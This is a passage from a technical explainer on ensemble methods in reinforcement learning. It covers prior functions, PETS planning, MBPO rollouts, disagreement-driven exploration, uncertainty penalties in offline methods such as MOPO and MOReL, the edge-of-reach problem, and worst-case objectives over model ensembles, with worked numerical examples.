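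Priors did not help everywhere. When Dwaracherla and colleagues gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the ensemble with priors did about as well as the one without, and light resampling improved the joint predictions. They also tested Thompson sampling on a problem with four actions and different amounts of noise. There, adding priors lowered regret, and perturbing the data as well lowered it further. Each choice was independent of the last, so the problem did not test deep exploration.

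Prior functions can also help a dynamics model. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty*, trained models with ten heads on 50,000 random steps of a small Pac-Man game. The averaged heads predicted the ghost's next position correctly 36% of the time without priors and 48% with them, compared with 23% for a single-headed model. A separate routine that corrected impossible predictions, such as frames with two ghosts, raised both ensembles to about 50%, removing most of the difference. Agents that planned with the prior-based models played more consistently. Ovalle and Lucas suggest that the priors kept the heads from becoming overconfident too early, but they didn't test this.

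### Larger agents

The evidence that prior functions help large agents is much weaker. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors with Noise*, cite an earlier finding that prior functions didn't improve bootstrapped DQN. They argue that the diversity from a fixed prior fades after many updates, so they instead add fresh random noise to the TD targets at every update. Their agent scored higher than the same agent without noise in most of the ten Atari games they examined closely, but each learning curve comes from a single training run, and they didn't run their own comparison with prior functions.

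Their argument applies to states the agent has visited often, where a posterior should also become narrow. If an agent stops improving there, the cause may be poor learning rather than too little uncertainty. Prior functions also help less in the many Atari games where small steps earn rewards.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues identify a problem that may explain some of the disappointing results. Because the TD target and the current estimate both contain the prior, the trainable network effectively learns from the altered reward

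r + γβp(s′, a′) − βp(s, a).

For example, if the true reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the scaled prior is 3 in the current state and −2 in the next, the network learns from a reward of −1.8 − 3 = −4.8. Along a complete path, all the prior terms except the first cancel, so an exact solution would still give the right values. A network that learns from samples has to fit all these artificial rewards before they cancel, and its errors can spread through later targets.

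Their remedy splits the trainable part into three networks. One learns ordinary values from the true rewards, another learns to cancel the prior for the states and actions in the data, and the third uses TD targets to pass back whatever part of the prior remains in later states. When they evaluated a fixed policy on cartpole swing-up, this separation made the estimated values more accurate. The spread also distinguished familiar from unfamiliar states better and followed the actual errors more closely.

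DEVOTE, the full algorithm, passes back the absolute size of the remaining prior and adds it to the estimated value as an exploration bonus. It also partly resets the exploration networks at regular intervals, because they otherwise become less able to adapt as the bonus shifts to new states. On continuous-control tasks, DEVOTE reached more new states and earned higher returns than strong competing methods. Random priors can therefore be useful beyond small grids, but this result depends on changes to their shape, their training and how the agent uses them.

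## How does PETS plan with several dynamics models?

The ensembles in the last three sections estimated values. PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, instead uses an ensemble of dynamics models to simulate where each plan would lead. Chua and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and it learned several simulated robot tasks from far less data than methods without a dynamics model. PETS scores a plan by its average return, so it neither rewards nor penalizes disagreement between members, though later methods added bonuses and penalties for it.

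### A Gaussian for each next state

Each ensemble member takes the current state and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with mean μ and a diagonal covariance matrix V. Training minimizes

Σₙ [eₙᵀ V(sₙ, aₙ)⁻¹ eₙ + log det V(sₙ, aₙ)], where eₙ = μ(sₙ, aₙ) − sₙ₊₁.

If the state is a single number, each transition contributes e²/v + ln v to the loss, where e is the prediction error and v is the predicted variance. For an error of 0.2, this comes to −0.61 when v = 0.01, −2.22 when v = 0.04 and 0.04 when v = 1. The loss is lowest when v equals the squared error, so it penalizes variances that are too small or too large. If the same action leads to scattered outcomes, the best variance is their average squared distance from the mean, so a member learns the amount of noise in each state.

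The ensemble members' predicted means tend to differ most where data are scarce. Their predicted variances are less reliable there, because the loss constrains them only at states in the data. Elsewhere the variances can take any value, and Chua and colleagues saw them occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity, which can disrupt planning.

PETS keeps each predicted variance roughly within the range it takes on the training data. It replaces the predicted log variance ℓ with ℓ_max − softplus(ℓ_max − ℓ), where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), and then applies a similar formula for the lower limit. If ℓ_max is 0, a log variance of 10 becomes almost exactly 0, so the variance is about 1 instead of about 22,000. This prevents extreme values but doesn't make the variance informative in unfamiliar states, where the agent has to rely on the disagreement between ensemble members.

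### From particles to an action

PETS starts with one trial of random actions and then repeats the following steps.

1. Train the five members on resamples of all the data so far.
2. At each time step, draw a set of candidate action sequences from a probability distribution.
3. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles. Move each particle forward by choosing a member and drawing the next state from that member's Gaussian.
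4. Score the sequence by its total reward, averaged over the particles.
5. Shift the distribution towards the sequences with the best scores, draw new candidates, and repeat for several rounds. This search is the cross-entropy method.
6. Execute only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real next state, and plan again from there.

Because the agent replans at every step, a wrong prediction about the distant future matters only if it changes the next action. But replanning this often takes a lot of computation. In a test of the search alone, Chua and colleagues used five rounds of 500 candidate action sequences, which worked much better on a running task than 2,500 purely random sequences. With 20 particles per candidate, a search of that size simulates 50,000 trajectories to choose a single action.

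The particles also make planning less sensitive to the length of the simulation. They drift apart over a long simulation, so the average reward depends less on later actions, and the search effectively ignores actions whose outcomes the models can't predict. A single deterministic model predicts one precise trajectory however long the simulation, even as its errors compound. In the half-cheetah task, where a two-legged figure learns to run, planning too far ahead with such a model led to poor performance.

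### One member per trajectory or one per step

Step 3 does not specify how long a particle stays with the same member. Chua and colleagues tested two rules. TS1 draws a new member at every time step, while TS∞ keeps one member for the whole trajectory.

Suppose the warehouse robot has never crossed a polished floor. One model predicts that the wheels will grip and each step will move the robot 1 metre forward. The other predicts that the wheels will spin and the robot will stay where it is. The plan is to drive forward for three steps.

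| Distance after three steps | Probability under TS∞ | Probability under TS1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1 m | 0 | 3/8 |
| 2 m | 0 | 3/8 |
| 3 m | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The average distance is 1.5 metres under both rules, but the variance is 2.25 under TS∞ and 0.75 under TS1. This difference can change the agent's choice even though the agent compares plans only by their average reward. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charger 3 metres away, the plan's expected reward is 0.5 under TS∞ and 0.125 under TS1. If the alternative is a guaranteed reward of 0.3, the robot crosses the floor only under TS∞.

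TS∞ suits an environment whose rules are unknown but fixed. For example, the floor's grip may be unknown, but it is the same at every step. TS1 plans as if the grip changed at random between steps, so the models' differences partly cancel.

Keeping one member per trajectory also allows the agent to split the total variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose both models add noise with a variance of 0.1 per step, or 0.3 after three steps. Under TS∞, the particles form two groups, one for each model. The average variance within the groups is 0.3 (aleatoric), and the variance between the group averages is 2.25 (epistemic). Under TS1, the total variance is 1.05, but it can't be split this way because most particles have used both models. The split is only approximate with few particles. If 20 particles divide evenly among five members, each group average is computed from four particles,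 and the noise remaining in it adds about 0.3/4, or 0.075, to the epistemic estimate.

PETS doesn't need the split, and TS1, which draws a new member for each prediction, has become the usual choice. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes this approach as the typical way to simulate with these ensembles.

Another approach, moment matching, replaces the members' predictions with one Gaussian that has the same overall mean and variance. After one step on the polished floor, half a metre is the most likely distance under this Gaussian, although neither model predicts it. Chua and colleagues found moment matching competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on half-cheetah. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) returns to this approximation because it avoids sampling members during planning.

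### The 2018 experiments

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a seven-jointed arm, pushing an object with that arm, and making the half-cheetah run. In fewer than 100 trials per task, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a dynamics model. On half-cheetah, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than SAC, a more data-efficient algorithm of the same kind. The learning curves show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs, so later drops in performance don't appear.

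Chua et al. removed the ensemble, the predicted variances, or both to find out which parts mattered. The full model did best on every task except cartpole, and a single network without predicted variances did worst. A single network with predicted variances generally did better than an ensemble without them. The choice between TS1, TS∞ and the other ways of simulating trajectories made much less difference than the choice of model.

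Predicted variances helped more than the ensemble, which is surprising because these tasks had no added noise. This may be because the variance also covers errors from the network's poor fit, which would make the planner rely less on predictions that tend to be wrong. In a separate test with random noise added to the robot's actions, ensembles with predicted variances performed better and more consistently than those without.

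### Averaging is not caution

The ensemble protects PETS mainly against overfitting. A planner that searches thousands of action sequences is likely to find some that look good only because the model is wrong. Suppose all five networks in an ensemble predict a return of 3 for one route. For a second route, whose true return is 1, four networks predict 1 and the fifth predicts 10. An agent with only the fifth network would take the second route. An agent that averages all five predictions gets 2.8 for that route and takes the first one instead.

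The same averaging can lead the agent to accept a serious risk. If four members predict a return of 1 for a plan and the fifth predicts −0.9, the average is 0.62. PETS ranks this plan above one for which all five predict 0.6. A cautious agent would penalize uncertainty or score each plan by its lowest predicted return.

PETS does not deliberately explore. Chua and colleagues noted that epistemic uncertainty could direct exploration but left this for future work. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) adds to PETS a bonus for plans on which the ensemble members' mean predictions differ and a penalty for plans with high predicted noise. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PETS mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as it simulates, so noise from outside disturbances can dominate long predictions. They filter out the noise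 during planning and report higher returns than related methods on simulated tasks with disturbances and on a real robot arm.

### From planning to practice data

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of ensemble to train a policy, so it doesn't need a new search before every action. Its algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), uses an ensemble with seven members. MBPO starts short simulated trajectories, called rollouts, from states in the replay buffer. The current policy chooses the actions, and a randomly drawn member predicts each next state, as in TS1. SAC then trains the policy on the simulated transitions.

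The rollouts are short because model errors accumulate. Janner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the policy's real return, which simplifies to

simulated return − 2r_max [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)].

Here k is the length of the rollout and r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy shift, ε_π, measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. Simulating one more step reduces the first term in the brackets by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and increases the second by ε_m/(1 − γ). The extra step therefore tightens the bound only if γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy shift of 0.10 and a model error of 0.09, the bound is tightest at k = 11.

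An earlier version of the bound used the model's error on the old data plus 2ε_π in place of ε_m. This sum is always greater than ε_π, so that version, taken literally, implied that the model should never be used. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how accurately trained models predict under new policies.

In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, while 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues credit the combination of ensembles and short rollouts with keeping the policy from exploiting the model's errors. Their experiments varied rollout length but not ensemble size, so they don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

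MBPO samples from its ensemble without measuring disagreement between the members. Several successors, including *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), use this disagreement to decide how far to simulate. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a rollout when any two members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the paper's test on a reaching task, this method did worse than the MBPO baseline, which does not use the rule.

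### Disagreement as a reward

An agent can also seek out disagreement between its models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five dynamics models on resampled data and used the variance of their predictions as the agent's reward. The models predicted features of the next image rather than its pixels.

This reward avoids the noisy TV problem, which affects rewards based on prediction error. Suppose an action flips a coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and half of the flips so far are heads. A model trained on squared error learns to predict 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however much data it gets. But if each model predicts the average of its own resample, the variance between models is 0.25/n after n flips, so the reward shrinks toward zero as the agent learns the odds. The variance is 0.025 after ten flips and 0.00025 after a thousand.

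In a simulated maze with a TV that showed random images, agents rewarded for disagreement between models did better than agents rewarded for prediction errors. Without the TV, the two did about equally well. Agents rewarded for disagreement also did better in Atari games where the previous action replaced the chosen one half the time. Disagreement between dropout samples worked less well than disagreement between separately trained models.

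The reward depends only on the current state, the action and the models, so the agent can use its gradient to improve the action directly. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm. In tests, 67% of its actions touched unfamiliar objects, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction errors. The prediction-error policy also had to learn by a less efficient method, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. An ensemble of full dynamics models also needs many more parameters than a single model. In the experiments in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement method's dynamics models had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for methods with one model.

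In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) reduced this computation by training only one large world model, which compresses images into a latent state and predicts how that state changes. They also trained five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the latent state and the action. Their agent, Plan2Explore, simulates trajectories in the world model and learns a policy that maximizes the disagreement among the small networks' predictions. It can therefore head for places it expects to be new, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction errors has to visit a place before it receives the reward.

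Sekar and colleagues justify the reward as an approximation to information gain, which is how much the next observation h is expected to reveal about the model's parameters w:

information gain = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a).

H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation, and the second is the noise that would remain if the parameters were known. The small networks assume the same noise everywhere, so the second term is constant and the gain is largest where their predictions are most spread out. If the noise actually varies, the same disagreement can correspond to very different information gains. For a Gaussian belief with a variance of 1, one observation reduces the variance to 0.5 if the noise variance is 1 but only to 0.99 if it is 100, yet the reward is the same in both cases.

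After exploring without any task, Plan2Explore used its world model to learn simulated tasks such as walking and running. On a range of these tasks, it performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent that had received the task rewards throughout training.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles of dynamics models remain common where the state is a short list of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a world model with five prediction heads for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. Each head is trained on its own resample of the training data, and the simulation stops when the heads' predictions differ too much.

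*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced Infoprop, a method that keeps the environment's noise in a simulated trajectory while tracking the epistemic uncertainty separately. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines Infoprop with an ensemble like the one in PETS to train agents that must stay safe.

*Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that, in models that learn from images, researchers often measure disagreement as Plan2Explore does, with several predictors of the latent state. But the leading agents don't always need an ensemble to act well. In 2020, Dreamer simulated with a single latent model. Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) learns from video and trains its policy inside one large dynamics transformer. Training five such networks would take about five times the computation, which may be why ensembles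 remain in use mainly in smaller models and as small additions to large ones.

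## How does disagreement become a penalty in offline learning?

A policy trained inside a learned dynamics model earns its reward from the model's predictions, whether or not they are right. Training therefore favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, a problem called model exploitation. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true return of 0, and the model's error on each is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The policy that looks best will have a predicted return of about 3.2, all of it error. An offline agent can't detect this error because it can't try the policy in the real environment.

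Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) saw this problem in *MOPO* when they trained MBPO on recordings of the four-legged Ant running straight ahead, but rewarded the policy for running at a 30-degree angle. The policy earned 14 on average, while the recorded episodes averaged 867. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) found in *MOReL* that a policy trained in a model without safeguards could match some leading model-free offline methods, but its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred more updates. Both papers propose penalizing a policy for going where the model may be wrong.

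### A lower bound on the true return

The theory behind MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) starts with an exact formula for how much a model misjudges a policy. Let V(s′) be the true value of state s′ under the policy, and let

G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) under the model) − (average of V(s′) in reality).

G is the amount by which one wrong prediction makes the next state look too valuable. The formula is then

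true return = model return − γ Σₜ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the states and actions come from trajectories simulated in the model.

To prove the formula, let Wⱼ be the expected return when the first j steps of a trajectory come from the model and the rest come from the real environment. W₀ is the true return, and Wⱼ approaches the model return as j grows. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition, followed by real steps in both cases, so the difference between them is γʲ⁺¹E[G]. Summing these differences gives the formula.

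Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts that the unopened door leads to a position one step from the dock, worth 1, so it values the door at 0.9. The door actually leads to a dead end, worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the model has no other errors on this route. G is then 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. Subtracting 0.9 × G from the model's value gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.41 = 0.53, the true value of the door.

The agent can't calculate G, because it knows neither the real transition nor the true values. But it can limit how large G might be. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than c = r_max/(1 − γ). G is then at most c times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. If u(s, a) is never smaller than this distance, then

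true return ≥ Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ)], with λ = γc.

The right-hand side is an ordinary return with an uncertainty penalty subtracted from each reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. The true return of the resulting policy is at least that of any other policy π minus 2λε(π), where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's simulated trajectories. One λε(π) comes from the penalty, and the other is there because the model's estimate of π's return may be too low by up to that amount. If u is small on trajectories like those in the data, the new policy therefore can't be much worse than the policy that collected the data.

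In theory, even a small model error incurs a large penalty. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a total variation distance of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a reward that can't exceed 1. Yu and colleagues also give a bound based on the distance between the predicted and actual next states. It can be tighter, but it requires a known limit on how quickly the value changes with the state, and such a limit generally can't be verified.

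### Where the ensemble comes in

No offline agent can measure u, since that would require knowing the real transition probabilities everywhere. MOPO estimates it with an ensemble like the one in PETS. The penalty is λ times the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tune λ instead of deriving it from the theory, because the right weight depends on how far the estimate is from the true error.

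The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm they tested. It justifies subtracting some measure of model error, but it gives no reason to believe that an ensemble provides that measure.

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) uses disagreement as a stopping rule. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT. In the theoretical version, the agent stays in HALT forever and receives the lowest possible reward at every step.

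Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its true value only by terms that shrink as the data grow. Pessimism has a price when the best policy has to pass through unknown territory. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss is at most

(2R_max/(1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ],

where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 73 if this happens after 100 steps but only 1.3 if it happens after 500. They also show that no offline algorithm can improve on their guarantee in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

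In MOReL's theory, "known" means that the model's error is guaranteed to be below a limit. The practical version trains four models from different starting weights and treats a state-action pair as known if no two of their predicted next states differ by more than a threshold. Agreement between the four models does not guarantee that their error is low, so MOReL has the same gap between theory and practice as MOPO.

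The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose two well-recorded parts of the warehouse are separated by two metres of floor that the log doesn't cover. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward over those two metres, and the robot then collects normal rewards on the other side. MOReL ends the simulated trip with a penalty at the first step on the unfamiliar floor if the models disagree enough there.

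In 2020, MOReL's scores averaged 64 over 12 D4RL datasets, and MOPO's averaged 37. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) later listed MOPO scores averaging 70 on version 2 of these datasets. The 2020 gap is therefore weak evidence that a stopping rule works better than a penalty.

### Five predictions, several penalties

Suppose five ensemble members predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 for the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the table below, μᵢ and σᵢ are member i's mean and standard deviation, and μ̄ is the average of the means. In the last column, the fifth prediction is 1.0 instead of 1.5.

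| Penalty | Formula | Fifth member predicts 1.5 | Fifth member predicts 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | max σᵢ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest pairwise difference | max \|μᵢ − μⱼ\| | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Largest distance from the average | max \|μᵢ − μ̄\| | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the means | √(variance of μᵢ) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √(variance of μᵢ + average of σᵢ²) | 0.23 | 0.12 |

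The first row shows MOPO's published penalty. It doesn't measure disagreement, so it stays at 0.10 when the fifth member disagrees with the others. MOReL compares the largest pairwise difference with a threshold. Adding a member can only raise that difference or leave it unchanged, so a threshold chosen for four members may be too strict for twenty. The ensemble standard deviation is computed over the mixture of the members' distributions, so it includes both their disagreement and the noise they predict.

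Later descriptions often overlook these differences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically based on ensemble disagreement, which is true of many later variants but not of MOPO's original formula. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) attribute the largest pairwise difference to Yu and colleagues, although it is MOReL's measure. They apply it to the members' reward predictions in a bargaining game, where this worked better than using differences in predicted transitions.

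Yu and colleagues did test disagreement, measured as the largest distance from the average. They also tested the model's actual error, which they could measure in some tasks by comparing its predictions with the simulator's output. The table below gives average returns. The first two tasks use data from a partly trained agent and keep the original reward. The other two reward a new behaviour. The half-cheetah is rewarded for jumping, though the data show it running, and Ant is rewarded for running at an angle.

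| Penalty | Half-cheetah, running | Two-legged walker | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Actual error | 6,984 | not measured | 3,819 | not measured |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

Using a penalty mattered much more than the choice of penalty, and it mattered mainly when the agent had to go beyond its data. The predicted standard deviation did better than disagreement on the two new behaviours, but the results varied a lot between runs. Without a penalty, the jumping returns had a standard deviation of 5,625, and MBPO, which is nearly the same algorithm as the unpenalized version, averaged 2,971. Penalizing the actual error didn't produce the highest jumping returns.

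A penalty that ignores disagreement can still work in these simulators because they are deterministic, so the predicted variance can reflect the network's own errors, as in the PETS experiments. In an environment with real randomness, the same penalty would also discourage risky actions whose odds the ensemble has learned well. If the robot's wheels slip at random in a corridor it has crossed ten thousand times, all five members may have learned the odds of slipping, yet each still predicts a large variance.

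A penalized policy can depart only so far from its data. When Yu and colleagues increased Ant's angle to 45 degrees, the average return was 2,571, but it fell to 841 at 60 degrees and −503 at 90 degrees.

The weight of the penalty can matter as much as its formula. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for the ANYmal D robot from recorded data alone. Their world model has five prediction heads, and they penalize the variance of the heads' means, which would be 0.044 in the example above. When the weight λ was 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed in tests on the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. When λ was 2 or above, the policies became too cautious, and a value in between worked best. Li and colleagues report deploying a policy on the physical robot, which they believe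 was the first such deployment of a walking policy learned by a model-based method entirely from offline data.

Yu and colleagues tried several combinations of penalty weight λ and rollout length on most datasets and reported the best final performance, which they could measure only by running the policies in the real environment. Choosing λ this way is difficult for a truly offline agent.

### Perfect dynamics, failed training

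If model errors are the reason for the penalty, a perfect model shouldn't need one. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. This removes all model error and ensemble disagreement, and because the simulator is deterministic, every penalty in the table of formulas becomes zero. In a random environment, the penalties that include predicted noise would remain. Without their penalties, MOPO, MOBILE (a leading method from 2023) and the method using MOReL's disagreement penalty are all the same algorithm.

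The next table gives normalized scores on nine D4RL datasets. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
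| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure. That is accurate for five of the nine datasets, but performance fell little or not at all on two of the three half-cheetah datasets.

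Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. MOPO's theory assumes that simulated trajectories run for a full episode, but in practice most methods use short rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does. Some states can then be reached only on the last step. The researchers call these edge-of-reach states.

Suppose the recorded positions along a passage run from 0 to 10 metres, the robot moves at most one metre per step, and each rollout has five steps. The robot can reach 15 metres only on the last step of a rollout that starts at 10, so no rollout includes an action taken at 15. The TD target for position 14 uses the estimated value of position 15, so training relies on that estimate but never corrects it. If the network values position 15 at 8, the target for position 14 is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The error passes back five steps and gives position 10 a value of 4.7, although no trip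 is worth more than 1. The policy then heads for position 15. Because a network generalizes, raising the values of nearby positions can also raise the value at 15, and the estimates can grow without limit.

Offline Q-learning without a model has the same problem with actions missing from the data. A dynamics model lets the agent try those actions, but short rollouts leave some states untested.

Two further checks support the explanation. In one run with a learned model, value estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. Values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the model's rewards were below 10 and close to the true ones. Sims and colleagues also built a simple task in which an agent moves around a plane, with true dynamics, 10-step rollouts and 30-step episodes. Training failed in the same way, and the final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge. Supplying the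 correct values only for edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states encountered, fixed the problem.

On this account, penalties worked on the benchmarks partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where the models disagree, so penalizing disagreement also discourages the policy from visiting them. The direct evidence for this overlap is modest. Sims and colleagues detect edge-of-reach states by the spread of an ensemble of Q-functions, and the correlation between this spread and MOPO's penalty was between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets.

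RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the dynamics penalty and trains an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten, on a shared target that uses their minimum, with an added term that keeps them diverse. The Q-functions tend to disagree at states that training never updates, so the minimum is low there. With learned models, RAVL averaged 77 on the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80 for MOBILE, so it does not improve on existing penalties in that setting. Sims and colleagues note that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate over short rollouts. Where a model makes larger errors, an agent may need both a dynamics penalty and the minimum over Q-functions, and they leave open how to balance the two.

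### Longer rollouts

One reply is that someone with a perfect model would simulate whole episodes, which would remove the artificial edge. The objection therefore applies more to penalties combined with short rollouts than to penalties in general. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the claim that MOReL does not need severely truncated rollouts, so MOReL may be less exposed to the objection than MOPO.

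Choosing a rollout length is harder when the model is imperfect. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that short rollouts rely on many biased value estimates, whose errors add up over a long task, while long rollouts accumulate errors in the predicted states. Recent methods have tried to make long rollouts accurate enough to use.

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates full episodes and keeps a penalty. An ordinary model feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next one. ADM-v2 can predict several steps ahead directly from a starting state and a list of actions, so it feeds its own predictions back in less often. It can also predict the state at a given time step from several earlier states. It uses the differences between those predictions as its uncertainty estimate, so a single network replaces the ensemble. The paper reports the best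 results so far for full-episode rollouts on D4RL and NeoRL, another set of offline benchmarks. Its theoretical argument still assumes that the estimate bounds the model's true error, which MOPO's practical penalty couldn't guarantee.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior and maximizes the average return over the ensemble's members. Each simulated trajectory follows one member, as in TS∞. The policy receives the episode's history as well as the current state, so it can learn to infer which member best fits the episode so far and adapt its actions.

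Ni and colleagues use two slot machines to illustrate the effect of removing the penalty. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no pulls of the second. The ensemble disagrees about ten times as much on the second machine, so an agent with a large enough penalty always chooses the first and wins about 50 times in 100 pulls. Suppose an agent without the penalty starts work by pulling the second machine ten times, then stays with whichever machine looks better. If the second machine never pays, this test lowers the agent's expected wins from 50 to 45. If it pays 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times.

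NEUBAY has no penalty for disagreement and relies mainly on long rollouts to prevent overestimated values. A target based on H simulated steps gives the final value estimate a weight of γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. An untested value at the end of a long rollout therefore has little influence on decisions at the start. NEUBAY still measures the standard deviation of the members' means, but uses it only to decide when to stop a rollout. It then uses the learned value to estimate the return from the rest of the episode, whereas MOReL treats stopping as a bad outcome.

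NEUBAY's rollouts regularly last 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. Across 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, it performed about as well as leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where copying recorded behaviour isn't enough.

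These benchmarks let the agent try an unfamiliar action and then recover. A wrong guess about a slot machine loses one pull, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar staircase may not get a second attempt. If the designer removes the penalty, the agent will take such risks whenever the ensemble's average predicted return favours them.

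## What does a handful of models say about the worst cases?

Before a robot tries an unfamiliar staircase, its designer may want to know how badly the attempt could end under any plausible model. The designer can treat the ensemble as a scenario set, a finite list of models that each represent one way the world might be. The agent then looks for a policy that does acceptably under the worst of these models. However, a short list contains few bad cases and may leave out the most harmful ones.

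### Five models and two policies

Suppose five equally likely models predict returns of 10, 9, 8, 7 and −4 for policy A, and 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 for policy B. An agent with K models can score a policy in four ways.

- The average is the sum of the returns divided by K.
- The worst case is the lowest return.
- The percentile at level α is the smallest number z for which at least a fraction α of the models return z or less.
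- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of the models.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 4.6 | A |
| 40th percentile | 7 | 4 | A |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 1.5 | 4.0 | B |
| Worst case | −4 | 4 | B |

The 40th percentile is the second-lowest return, so it doesn't depend on how low the lowest one is. If A's worst return fell from −4 to −400, its 40th percentile would still be 7. CVaR does depend on the size of the loss. As α grows, A's good results offset more of its bad one, and the two policies have the same CVaR at α = 70%.

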